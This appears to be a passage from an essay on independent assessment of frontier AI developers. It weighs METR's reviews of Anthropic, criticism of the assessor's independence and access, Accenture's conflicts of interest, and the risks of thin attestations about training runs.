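Brundage and colleagues want developers of advanced models to accept level 1 audits as a minimum, and the leading companies to move to level 2 soon. They argue that even limited audits provide more evidence than a company's assessment of itself. METR's reviews support this, since they exposed a miscounted survey answer and a public statement that was less informative than the private one. METR didn't have to assume that Anthropic was lying to find either problem. Assessors also need practice, because nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

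Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that such arrangements could do harm. Gyges contends that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had cited bank supervision as a precedent, but Gyges considers the plan worse than bank supervision because a bank cannot send its supervisor away.

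The November assessment partly supports this criticism. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies apart from free use of their models, so it does not depend on fees as Andersen did. But it cannot do this work without access, and access can influence an assessor much as fees influence an auditor.

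Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm, carries a more familiar risk, a conflict of interest. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for evaluating AI. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in people trusting the products it will assess. Gujarat's pollution board dealt with a similar conflict by assigning auditors at random and fixing their fees. This requires many competent auditors, but few organisations can yet assess the most advanced models.

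Cotra takes a position between the two sides, arguing that it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' claims and that assessors should investigate important questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Other scientists could then judge whether the assessors did good work, and companies would find it harder to benefit from a friendly assessor. METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration fell well short of that standard because the company removed most of the best evidence, though METR did tell readers about the removal.

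A weak attestation is worse than none if people rely on it instead of asking for something better, as investors did with Wirecard's summary of its Singapore inquiry. METR's published reviews are less likely to mislead because they explain their limits and sometimes contradict the company. A one-sentence confirmation that a developer had run no forbidden training would be much riskier, because readers could not tell whether the assessor had compiled its own list of training runs or only sampled the developer's.

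Until assessors can build such a list, they could attest only to the runs they examined and state that others may exist. Brundage and colleagues also want assessors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do when they qualify an opinion. That would discourage developers from withholding records, but drawing such conclusions will be difficult for an assessor whose access the developer can end.
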